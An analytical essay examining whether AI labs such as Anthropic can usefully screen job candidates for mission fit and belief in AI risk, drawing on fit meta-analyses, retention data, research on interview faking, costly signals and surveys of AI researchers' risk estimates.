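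Fit on values seems to predict staying better than other kinds of fit do. In the five samples that measured values alone, covering 942 people, Arthur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between fit and staying, and the lower credibility value was above zero. This is the strongest support for values interviews in either meta-analysis, but it may depend on how researchers calculate fit. Among all the samples on staying, the correlation averaged 0.45 in the four that calculated fit by correlating a person's profile with the organisation's. It was 0.06 in one sample that subtracted the scores instead, which had more people than those four combined.

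If people who fit badly leave sooner, long-serving staff should fit better than recent arrivals, but Kristof-Brown and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between fit and length of service across 28 samples. This is weak evidence that fit doesn't affect retention, because length of service also depends on when a company was hiring.

The direction of a mismatch also seems to matter. A few studies measure separately how much of something people want from work and how much the organisation provides. According to Kristof-Brown and colleagues, attitudes fell sharply when people got less than they wanted, but hardly at all when they got more. If the same is true of caution about AI, a sceptic at a very careful nonprofit might be content, while a worried researcher might be miserable at a company that moves too fast for her. A screen for AI-risk belief would reject the sceptic and hire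 the researcher. These studies measured attitudes, not resignations, so this is only a guess about who would leave.

### Staff are not applicants

All of Arthur and colleagues' samples on job performance consisted of people who already had the job, including those in studies that measured fit first and performance later, which found a correlation of 0.12. Arthur and colleagues also asked 43 consulting and research organisations for unpublished data, but none had any that was usable.

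An employer needs to know about applicants, who probably differ more from one another than staff do. People who dislike an organisation's values are less likely to apply, to get an offer or to stay. When everyone in a study has similar scores, the scores can't predict much, a problem that psychologists call range restriction. The standard correction is

corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

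where r is the correlation among staff, and u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among staff. If applicants' scores were one and a half times as spread out, a correlation of 0.15 among staff would become 0.22 among applicants.

Arthur and colleagues could not apply this correction, because the studies did not report u. They concede that their estimates may be too low. However, some of their studies of attitudes covered applicants, and fit correlated less strongly with attitudes among applicants (0.37) than among staff (0.44). Applicants also have a reason to fake fit, which staff filling in a researcher's questionnaire mostly lack.

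### What an interviewer sees

Most employers rely on an interviewer's impression of fit rather than comparing rankings, and that impression may have little to do with a candidate's values. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that perceived fit correlated with job offers at 0.50, while measured fit correlated at 0.03. For the intention to hire, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.18.

The high figures are unsurprising, since an interviewer who likes a candidate tends both to say that the candidate fits and to recommend an offer. The 0.03 figure is more troubling because, although it comes from only six samples and 918 people, it suggests that interviewers who hire for fit mostly respond to something other than a match between the candidate and the organisation. In Rivera's study of elite firms, interviewers often responded to hobbies and manner.

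The correlation of 0.38 between values and staying comes from researchers measuring the values of people who already work somewhere. An interviewer would have to measure the same thing in an applicant within an hour, so an employer can't use that figure to defend an interviewer's impression.

Set questions and scoring might make interviews about fit more useful. Arthur and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis in which structured interviews about organisational fit seemed to predict performance, though it included only four such studies. Anthropic relies partly on training its interviewers. In *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an article by the venture capital firm SignalFire, the Anthropic recruiter Nick Lewis says that interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training. The 30-day minimum gives them little time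 to learn what the company values.

### How other methods compare

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set their revised validities for job performance beside the ones that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998, which employers and researchers had relied on for decades. This is a selection:

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Level that about nine in ten workplaces exceed |
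|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In about nine workplaces out of ten, a structured interview predicts performance better than fit does on average. This comparison slightly favours fit, because Arthur and colleagues corrected for errors in measuring both fit and performance, whereas Sackett and colleagues corrected only for errors in measuring performance. Employers have to use imperfect measures of fit, so the comparable figure for fit is between 0.12 and 0.15.

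The argument over the revised estimates is about how to correct for range restriction. About 80% of the studies behind them tested current staff, whom employers had usually chosen by some other method, so staff scores were probably almost as spread out as applicants' scores. Earlier summaries still applied a large correction from studies of applicants to these studies. Sackett and colleagues make no correction where they have no sound estimate of the restriction, so the revised figure is too low wherever staff scores really did vary much less than applicants' scores.

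Sackett and colleagues say that people who complained about the lower figures were mostly disappointed by them and did not dispute them. Some practitioners were relieved, because they had never been able to match the old figures in their own workplaces. The choice of estimates hardly matters for judging fit, since structured interviews and work samples have at least twice the validity of fit on either set.

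Anthropic has screened for values since it began, so range restriction would cause a study of its own staff to understate how useful the culture interview is. A study of staff should give roughly the right answer at a company that has never screened for values.

Fit could still be worth measuring if it improves on the predictions of other methods. Suppose an employer already uses structured interviews with a validity of 0.42 and adds a measure of fit with a validity of 0.15. If the two are unrelated, their combined validity is √(0.42² + 0.15²), or about 0.45, which is a small gain in predicting performance. Fit might be better at predicting what people do after they leave, but neither meta-analysis covered that.

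### Retention at the AI labs

The best-known figures for AI companies come from SignalFire (2025), which estimated what share of new staff were still at each company after two years. Anthropic kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023 (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*).

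SignalFire's later article with Lewis attributes Anthropic's retention to mission alignment and says that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. The article does not test this claim, for example by comparing people who scored well in the culture interview with people who scored badly. SignalFire's original report offered other explanations, including autonomy, flexible working and Claude's popularity among developers.

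The figures can't settle the matter. They come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and may not keep up to date. Anthropic was also small at the time. If it had hired 150 people in that period (an invented number), the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so its two-point lead over DeepMind could be due to chance. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's retention was hard to assess because both companies had short histories and small workforces.

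The companies also employ different kinds of people. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta, so it compared a small AI lab with a very large social media company. SignalFire (2026) reports that about 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave, presumably per year, compared with about 13% of sales and design staff. A company with mostly engineers would therefore keep more of its people even if it never asked about values. Keeping 80% of staff over two years means losing about 10.6% a year, which is no better than the rate for engineers at large companies. However, new staff may be more likely to leave than established staff.

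Newer figures instead measure how many researchers and advanced engineers joined each lab for every one who left. Fortune (2026) cites ratios from the data company Zeki of 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta in 2025, and about 2 at DeepMind in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios depend heavily on growth, so two companies that are equally good at keeping staff can have very different ratios. Suppose each starts the year with 1,000 people and loses 100. If one doubles in size, it hires 1,100 people and has a ratio of 11. If the other grows by a tenth, it hires 200 and has a ratio of 2.

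Anthropic has grown so fast that its early retention is weak evidence about its present workforce. Fortune put its staff at 2,500 earlier in 2026, and Fore put it at 5,300 in November. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, most of the staff joined too recently to have stayed for two years.

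In its October 2026 filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic warned investors that it is "highly dependent" on its founders, top managers and most important technical staff, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). It also warned that the business could suffer if rapid growth weakened its culture. Neither warning includes a staff turnover rate.

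### Equity and prestige

Rising equity could produce high retention even if nobody cared about the mission, because employees usually have to stay at a company before their stock vests, or becomes theirs. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic after four months told Mills that no stock vests there in the first six months.

Suppose two engineers each receive stock worth $400,000 that vests evenly over four years. After two years, half of it is still unvested, and the first engineer's stock price has not changed while the second's has risen tenfold. Leaving would cost the first engineer $200,000, which a new employer could easily make up, but it would cost the second $2 million. The second engineer is much more likely to stay, and an outsider looking at LinkedIn could mistake this for commitment.

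Prestige has a similar effect. Lewis's article reports that candidates accept 88% of Anthropic's offers for technical roles and 95% of those for sales and marketing roles. Fortune (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. People who already work at the company others want to join have fewer attractive alternatives. The mission may help attract them, but so may the technology, the colleagues and the prospect of getting rich.

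In the summer of 2025, Meta made very large offers to researchers at rival labs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match them and said that his employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. This counts against a purely financial explanation, because anyone who turned Meta down gave up a great deal of guaranteed money. But they may have expected their Anthropic stock to be worth more, and given how much its price rose, many of them would have been right.

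Anthropic could run a fairer test on its own records by comparing people who joined in the same quarter, did the same kind of job and received similar grants, and checking whether those with better culture interview scores stayed longer. Kedrosky suggests that early employees may hold stock at much lower prices than recent ones, so comparing people who joined in different years would confuse the effect of commitment with that of money. The company would need about 130 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. Its interviewers would also need to have recorded a score for each candidate, not just a pass or fail.

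## Whether an interview can tell conviction from rehearsal

Even good records of interview scores would be of little use to Anthropic if every candidate had learned to give the same answers. Candidates who want the job have a reason to say what the interviewer hopes to hear, whether or not they care about the mission.

### When an answer costs nothing

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how an employer can learn about a quality it cannot see. It can look for something that people with the quality do and others don't, because doing it takes the others more money or effort. The difference has to be large enough that only people with the quality find it worthwhile. By contrast, economists call a statement cheap talk if making it takes no money or effort and nobody can check it.

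Suppose an engineer who doesn't care about the mission would earn $200,000 a year more at an AI company than she does now. If claiming in the interview that she puts the mission before money raises her chance of an offer from 50% to 80%, the lie is worth 0.3 × $200,000, or $60,000, in the first year alone. Asking about her motives would screen her out only if lying had a downside that outweighed this gain.

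The pay in this example is realistic. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic. *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* (Forlini, 2026) cites anonymous posts about offers worth $935,000 a year at OpenAI and $620,000 at Anthropic, including stock.

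New hires have less to gain from Anthropic's stock than its early staff did. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91 before the stock market launch. The shares then sold for $83. People who join now presumably get stock at close to the market price, so they profit only if it keeps rising.

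This makes the question about the stock going to zero even easier to answer, because candidates don't yet own the shares they say they would give up. Existing staff could also protect themselves by selling up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*.

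Claims that an interviewer can't check can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A candidate who would hate working at a cautious company has a reason to admit it and look elsewhere, but high pay weakens that reason.

Lying is also harder for people who dislike it. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) found that among 156 students, those who valued honesty more reported less faking in job interviews (a correlation of −0.39). But this reluctance to lie separates honest candidates from dishonest ones, whatever they think of the mission. If a question has an obvious right answer, uncommitted candidates can pass it by lying, so it screens out only those who won't lie.

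### What coaching buys

Bloomberg reported in a television segment that applicants to Anthropic spend an average of $4,600 on private interview coaching. The Decoder gives that average only for "some applicants", and adds that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees run the coaching anonymously.

Aline Lerner, who founded the interview preparation firm Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if your salary then goes up by $200,000. At that raise, $4,600 of coaching pays for itself within a year if it increases the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points. Lerner sells coaching, so she has a financial interest in making it sound worthwhile. When a Bloomberg presenter asked whether the coaching works, the reporter described what it includes but gave no results.

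It is also unclear how much of the $4,600 goes toward preparing for questions about values. Interviewing.io prepares people for every round, including coding and system design, and an applicant who struggles with those may spend most of the money on them.

The firm does give detailed advice on values, though. *Anthropic’s Interview Process & Questions* recommends reading two essays by Dario Amodei and Anthropic's statement of its views on safety, and choosing examples "with real ethical weight". It tells candidates to work out beforehand how they felt about those events, and to raise any disagreements with Amodei's writing. It also explains how to recognise a rehearsed answer, which tends to be "clean, complete, and emotionally flat", whereas someone answering genuinely may start in the wrong place and correct themselves.

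Interviewing.io means this as a warning against memorising answers, but a candidate could equally use it to rehearse hesitation. Likewise, if interviewers reward thoughtful criticism of the company, candidates will prepare some. OpenAI, which is trying out a "mission interview" on applicants to its marketing and human resources teams, told Forlini that there is no right answer and that scepticism is welcome. This removes the incentive to pretend to agree, but candidates will still try to work out what kind of scepticism interviewers like.

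Rehearsed answers can be sincere, since committed candidates prepare too, and some people may read Amodei's essays for the interview and find them persuasive. Anthropic forbids applicants to have Claude write their answers, because the result would include experiences they never had, but it has to rely largely on candidates' honesty to enforce this. It does allow them to practice with Claude, which costs very little, so people who can't afford a coach can also rehearse.

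### How much candidates fake

Levashina and Campion asked job-seeking students to rate anonymously how much they had used dozens of kinds of faking, from 1 (to no extent) to 5 (to a very great extent). In one study, 85 students answered within 24 hours of a real interview. Of these, 95% had adjusted their opinions to match the interviewer's, and 91% had exaggerated how well they fit the job or the organisation.

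These percentages include people who faked only slightly. The average scores were 2.5 for opinions and 2.3 for fit, between "a little" and "a moderate extent". Making things up was less common, but 75% admitted to some of it, which could be as minor as a white lie.

About half of the 85 students got another interview or an offer. Flattery and pretending to share the interviewer's opinions made no detectable difference to who did, but making up experiences and achievements made a large one. Levashina and Campion estimate that a typical student in a first interview had a 31% chance of success without inventing anything and a 77% chance after inventing "to a little extent". They advise caution about these figures, and the sample is small. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a values interviewer should worry more about a candidate who invents a moral dilemma than about one who pretends to agree.

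Applicants also adapt their faking to the employer. *Faking to Fit in* (Roulin and Krings, 2020) reports six studies in which about 1,500 American adults played applicants for a desirable job. They learned about the company's culture from employee reviews or an email supposedly from a friend who worked there, then filled in a personality questionnaire. A few weeks later they filled it in again honestly.

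When the company was competitive, people claimed to be less humble, less forgiving and even less honest than they were. When it was innovative, they claimed to be more imaginative and more willing to take risks. The effect was slightly weaker when they could choose companies whose values they shared. An applicant to a safety organisation would presumably claim to be more worried about AI than they are, but these studies didn't test that.

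The same effect is harder to show in interviews than on questionnaires. In a job interview experiment, Canagasuriam and Roulin (2021, *The Effect of Organizational Culture on Faking in the Job Interview*) found that a company's culture did not change how much applicants faked. It affected which traits they faked, but only indirectly, by shaping their idea of the ideal candidate. Anthropic publishes its values, so its applicants can form that idea easily.

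### Questions that invite faking

Levashina and Campion also tested which questions people fake most. They gave 151 students mock interviews for a course, with ten questions either about the past (such as a time when others opposed the student's good idea) or about a hypothetical case. Interviewers asked follow-up questions in 81 of the interviews and none in the other 70. Afterwards the students rated their own faking from 1 to 5:

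| Type of question | Without follow-up | With follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Hypothetical case | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Levashina and Campion found that follow-up questions increased faking, though they had expected a decrease. In informal conversations afterwards, students said they could tell from the follow-ups which answers mattered.

Anthropic's question about the stock is hypothetical, and its interviewers are known for probing, so it resembles the questions that students faked most. Asking about a real moral quandary is better, although probing may encourage faking there too. The follow-ups in the experiment were generic, such as "Why?" and "Could you please elaborate?" An interviewer who asks who else was in the room and what they would say might be harder to fool. Questions about the past mainly reduced exaggeration and flattery, and did not reduce outright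 invention.

### Whether interviewers notice

Interviewing.io says that Anthropic's interviewers are experienced at telling internalised views from memorised ones. Research on other interviewers gives reason to doubt this. Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014) suggest in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews* that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through applicants.

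The same three psychologists tested this in five experiments, reported in *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview*. They had 246 professional interviewers and 270 novices watch videos of interviews and mark when they thought an applicant was trying to make a good impression, honestly or deceptively. The interviewers often judged this wrongly, and the experienced ones did no better than the others.

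Warning candidates not to fake their answers doesn't seem to work either. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* describes three experiments with different ways of discouraging faking in interviews. None of the methods reduced it, and warnings made some applicants think worse of the process.

Interviewers may still mark down dishonest answers without recognising them as dishonest. *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire* (Roth, Klehe and Willhardt, 2021) found that deceptive answers indirectly lowered interviewers' ratings because they sounded less plausible, while honest self-promotion raised ratings. But the students who made things up seemed to benefit from it, so the evidence on whether faking helps candidates is mixed.

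For some purposes, it may not matter much whether a candidate's conviction is real or rehearsed. Roulin and Krings point out that someone who can work out what a company wants and adapt to it may have social skills that are useful in the job. An employer hiring a salesperson might therefore be content with a candidate who fakes well. But an interview that can be faked gives an employer very little information about what a researcher will do when nobody is checking.

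### What a pass is worth

How much faking damages a screen depends on the base rate, the share of candidates who are committed to begin with. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidates are committed and that 80% of them pass the values interview. The result then depends on how many of the other 700 pass:

| | Half of the others pass | One in five of the others passes |
|---|---|---|
| Committed candidates who pass | 240 | 240 |
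| Other candidates who pass | 350 | 140 |
| Committed share of those who pass | 41% | 63% |

Without an interview, the share of committed candidates would be 30%. An interview that half of the uncommitted candidates pass raises it by only 11 percentage points, so most of the people who pass are still uncommitted. If coaching raised uncommitted candidates' pass rate on the same interview from one in five to one in two, the gain would shrink by two-thirds.

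A quicker way to get these figures is to use odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (committed pass rate / others' pass rate)

Before the interview, the odds that a candidate is committed are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If 80% of committed candidates and 50% of the others pass, multiplying the odds by 80/50 gives 0.69, so 41% of those who pass are committed. If only 20% of the others pass, multiplying by 80/20 raises the odds to 1.71 and the share to 63%. Only the ratio of the two pass rates affects the odds, so a tough interview isn't necessarily a good one. If 40% of committed candidates and 30% of the others pass, the interview rejects two-thirds of all candidates, yet only 36% of those who pass are committed.

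According to Interviewing.io, Anthropic's recruiters say that most candidates fail at the culture interview. Even if that is true, a high failure rate doesn't prove that the interview works, because it doesn't show which candidates fail.

A weak interview can be good enough when most applicants are already committed. If 80% are, as might be true of a small nonprofit with low pay, an interview that passes 80% of committed applicants and 50% of the others would leave a pool that is 86% committed. Most of the people it rejects, though, would also be committed (160 of 260, if 1,000 apply).

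### The candidate who would not be happy

In answer to an Anthropic interviewer's question, an anonymous applicant said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. Mills does not report whether the applicant got the job, but the question could easily penalise honest applicants, since people committed to the mission don't want to lose their savings either.

The interviewer may have had a better reason to dislike the answer. The question was about a case where doing good conflicts with building a sustainable business. The applicant answered that they wanted to do both, so the interviewer still didn't know what they would do in that case.

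If interviewers do mark down such candour, the interview could work less well than picking names at random. Suppose committed candidates answer frankly and 40% of them pass, while the others have learned what to say and 50% of them pass. With the same 1,000 candidates, 120 committed people and 350 others get through. The committed share falls from 30% of candidates to 26% of those who pass.

Publicity makes rehearsed answers more likely over time. Applicants described the question on Blind, Mills reported it in August 2026, and Fore repeated it the next day along with an answer that had apparently been poorly received. Anyone who prepares for the interview now knows to avoid that answer, so the people most likely to give it are those who have not prepared or who insist on being frank.

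### Signals that cost more

An employer can learn more from what candidates have given up than from what they say they would give up. The hypothetical security engineer turned down a better-paid job because she wanted to protect people from attacks, and she did so before anyone was interviewing her. Someone who cared only about money would probably have taken the job. Unpaid research or volunteering can be good evidence for the same reason, as long as the candidate didn't do it mainly to get hired.

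References can make it riskier for candidates to invent stories. According to Interviewing.io, Anthropic asks referees how a candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work. If a candidate describes a moral quandary in an interview and a referee then describes the same events, the candidate's story must be roughly true. Candidates usually choose their referees, so references are better for checking facts than for getting a frank opinion.

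A large enough donation pledge can separate candidates with conviction from those who have rehearsed it. Suppose a job is worth $800,000 more over four years than a candidate's present one, and a pledge raises the chance of an offer from 50% to 80%. A candidate who doesn't value giving expects to gain $400,000 without a pledge (0.5 × $800,000) and 0.8 × ($800,000 − P) with a pledge of P dollars, so pledging benefits them only if P is below $300,000.

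Suppose another candidate values each dollar given away at 70 cents, so giving a dollar costs them only 30 cents. This candidate will pledge up to $1 million. A pledge of $500,000 would therefore distinguish the two candidates, but a pledge of $200,000 would not, because both would make it.

Pledges to donate stock work as a screen only if people keep them. A pledge that a new employee can quietly drop is no better evidence than an interview answer. A pledge is also evidence of generosity rather than commitment to the employer's mission, since someone who thinks AI risk is imaginary might happily give half their stock to a malaria charity.

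Giving up a large percentage of one's wealth doesn't always cause hardship either. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Fore put their stakes at about $19.9 billion each at the launch price, so each would still have roughly $4 billion. They will give up an enormous amount of money, but the pledge doesn't show how they would react to losing their entire stake.

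### Pay and the people it attracts

Accepting a nonprofit's low pay is a costly signal of commitment, even if the nonprofit didn't intend it as a test, because people who mainly want money apply elsewhere. Two field experiments tested whether better rewards attract applicants who are less motivated to help others.

In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno varied how much people expected to earn in a new job promoting health in Ugandan villages. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants and made the post more likely to be filled. But it made the job seem less useful to the community and put off the most socially motivated people, who stayed longer and performed better when hired.

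Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee found a more hopeful result in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020). When Zambia recruited for a new health post, some advertisements stressed career prospects and others service to the community. The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, but the more talented people among them were as prosocial as anyone, and they got the jobs. They did better work than those hired through the service advertisements, and child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served.

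The experiments show that better rewards can make the applicant pool less prosocial, but their results differ on whether this harms the work. One likely reason is that the Zambian recruiters could pick the best from a larger pool, while in Uganda higher pay helped to fill posts that might otherwise have stayed empty. Anthropic has plenty of applicants, so its position looks more like that of the Zambian recruiters. But the Zambian result depended on the most able applicants being as prosocial as the rest, and it is unclear whether that is true of engineers applying for jobs that pay several hundred thousand dollars. Those salaries are also a much stronger temptation than a rural health worker's career prospects.

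### Who cannot afford to signal

A sacrifice separates committed people from others only if they can all afford it about equally well. Six months of unpaid research costs two engineers the same in lost wages, but one may have savings while the other supports her parents. If only the first does the research, the employer has learned which of them could afford to, not which is more committed. People with young children, student debts or a visa that ties them to one employer would also struggle to do unpaid research, however much they care about the mission.

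Pledges of future stock exclude fewer people than low salaries do, because nobody has to pay until the stock is worth something, while a low salary excludes people for as long as the job lasts. An employer could reduce the unfairness by accepting many kinds of evidence and judging each in light of the candidate's finances. Someone who reported a safety fault while supporting a family on one salary may have risked more than someone who spent a year volunteering on their parents' money.

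## How much a belief requirement shrinks the hiring pool

Even if every candidate told the truth, an employer that requires belief in AI risk would turn away skilled people who don't hold it. How many it loses depends on how common the belief is among people who could do the work, and on how many of those who don't hold it would have applied. Nearly all the evidence on how common the belief is comes from surveys of AI researchers, so there is little evidence about accountants or security engineers.

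### How many researchers hold the belief

The share of researchers who would pass runs from 3% to 77%, depending on the question.

The lowest figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs each came up more often. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full list of answers, which includes alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these account for at most 12% of answers, because one answer could count in up to three categories.

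But a person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about a harm they consider more likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is certain that AI will flood elections with lies might well name election lies as their biggest worry.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the highest figure, from a much smaller survey of 111 experts: 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

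For actual probabilities, the main source is still a survey from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, heard from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of AI better than humans at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Here are the three surveys side by side, from the strictest requirement to the loosest:

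| What a researcher would have to say | Share who said it | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is my main worry about AI | 3% | 3,718 |
| The chance of extinction or something as bad is at least 10% | 38–51% | 655 to 2,704, depending on wording |
| The chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 5% | 58% | 2,704 |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 1,329 |
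| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 111 |

The security engineer who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could honestly agree with the last two statements but not the others.

The range of 38% to 51% comes from four similar questions. Grace and colleagues asked all the researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 38% put at least 10% on the worst. They also asked three separate groups how likely AI was to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the group asked the general question, 47% answered at least 10%. The share was 41% in the group asked only about the next hundred years, and 51% in the group asked about extinction through a loss of human control. The 51% is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but the gap between 47% and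 51% could be chance, since different people answered the two questions.

Other effects of wording are far too large to be chance. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk were nearly a million times lower when the question listed the odds of other rare events. If an interviewer sets the bar at 10%, whether a candidate passes may depend on how the question is worded.

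How many candidates qualify also depends on what "catastrophe" means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, but a catastrophe could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A candidate could expect a catastrophe of that size and still think the idea of extinction absurd.

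### Who answers the surveys

Most researchers invited to the two large surveys did not respond. Grace and colleagues got answers from 15% of the people they contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, puts it at 4%. The higher figure includes all 7,595 people who began the questionnaire, out of about 99,500 invited, and the lower one includes only the 4,260 whose answers were analyzed (4.3%).

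The 2023 figures are too high if worried researchers were more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises this possibility, and reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the questions were framed. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are.

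Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people had no strong feelings about AI risk to draw them into the survey.

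AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of the people who didn't respond to the survey declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, and the other nonrespondents had the same views as the respondents, the 38% would fall to about 35%. That is a smaller change than rewording the question makes.

### Whether views have moved

Researchers worried less about AI in 2023 than in 2022, even though they expected it to advance sooner. The share who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, while the year by which they gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey covered four more publication venues, but researchers from the original two had much the same views as the rest.

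More recent evidence suggests greater concern. In 2023, 35% of researchers told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The comparison is rough because researchers can feel optimistic about a slower pace without wanting to impose one.

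In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warning of "a real risk" that AI will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that these employees are willing to voice this concern in public, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

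There are no good figures for researchers' estimates of AI risk in 2026. In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the estimates of 241 AI models with those of human researchers, but it still used the researchers' answers from 2023. The share of researchers whose estimates are above the 10% threshold is probably higher now, but nobody knows by how much.

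### From researchers to applicants

A rough estimate of the pool multiplies three numbers:

pool = people with the skills × share who pass the belief requirement × share willing to take the job

The first number is about 20,000, which is how many authors at the six venues AI Impacts found contact details for. O'Donovan and colleagues counted 165,226 people who published AI-related papers between 2020 and early 2024, but that includes people in other fields who only use AI, so 20,000 is a better guess for demanding research jobs. The second number comes from the surveys. There is no good figure for the third, so this estimate assumes that 5% of qualified researchers would take a job at a safety organisation.

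The pool is then 1,000 people with no belief requirement. Requiring a risk estimate of at least 5% leaves 580 of them, and requiring at least 10% leaves between 380 and 510. If candidates had to name existential risk as their main worry, 34 would remain.

These totals could be badly wrong. If 20,000 to 165,000 people are qualified and 1% to 10% of them are willing, the 10% belief threshold leaves between 76 and about 8,400 people. The proportion lost looks more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how many people are qualified. But the calculation assumes that worried and unworried researchers are equally willing to apply, and they almost certainly aren't.

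People who seek out discussions of AI risk are much more worried than the field as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The wording and the populations differed, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to come. Changing jobs takes far more commitment than attending a talk, so self-selection may be even stronger among job applicants.

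Field found a similar divide between professions. Asked whether they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship programme. Their jobs may also have shaped their views.

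The effect on the pool is large. Of the 20,000 qualified researchers, suppose that 8,000 hold the belief and 12,000 don't:

| | Believers who would apply | Others who would apply | Share of applicants lost to the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of each group is willing | 400 | 600 | 60% |
| 10% of believers and 1% of the others are willing | 800 | 120 | 13% |

A nonprofit with modest pay probably resembles the second row, while a company with very high pay would be closer to the first and would lose more of its applicants by requiring the belief.

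In the second row, an interview that wrongly fails one believer in five shrinks the pool more than the requirement itself, because it rejects 160 believers and fewer than 160 sceptics applied.

Unfamiliar vocabulary could cause many of those mistakes. Only 21% of Field's experts said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, employers could enlarge the pool by explaining the arguments. But the experts' views hardly changed after they read a short passage about AI, so a reading list sent before the interview probably won't be enough.

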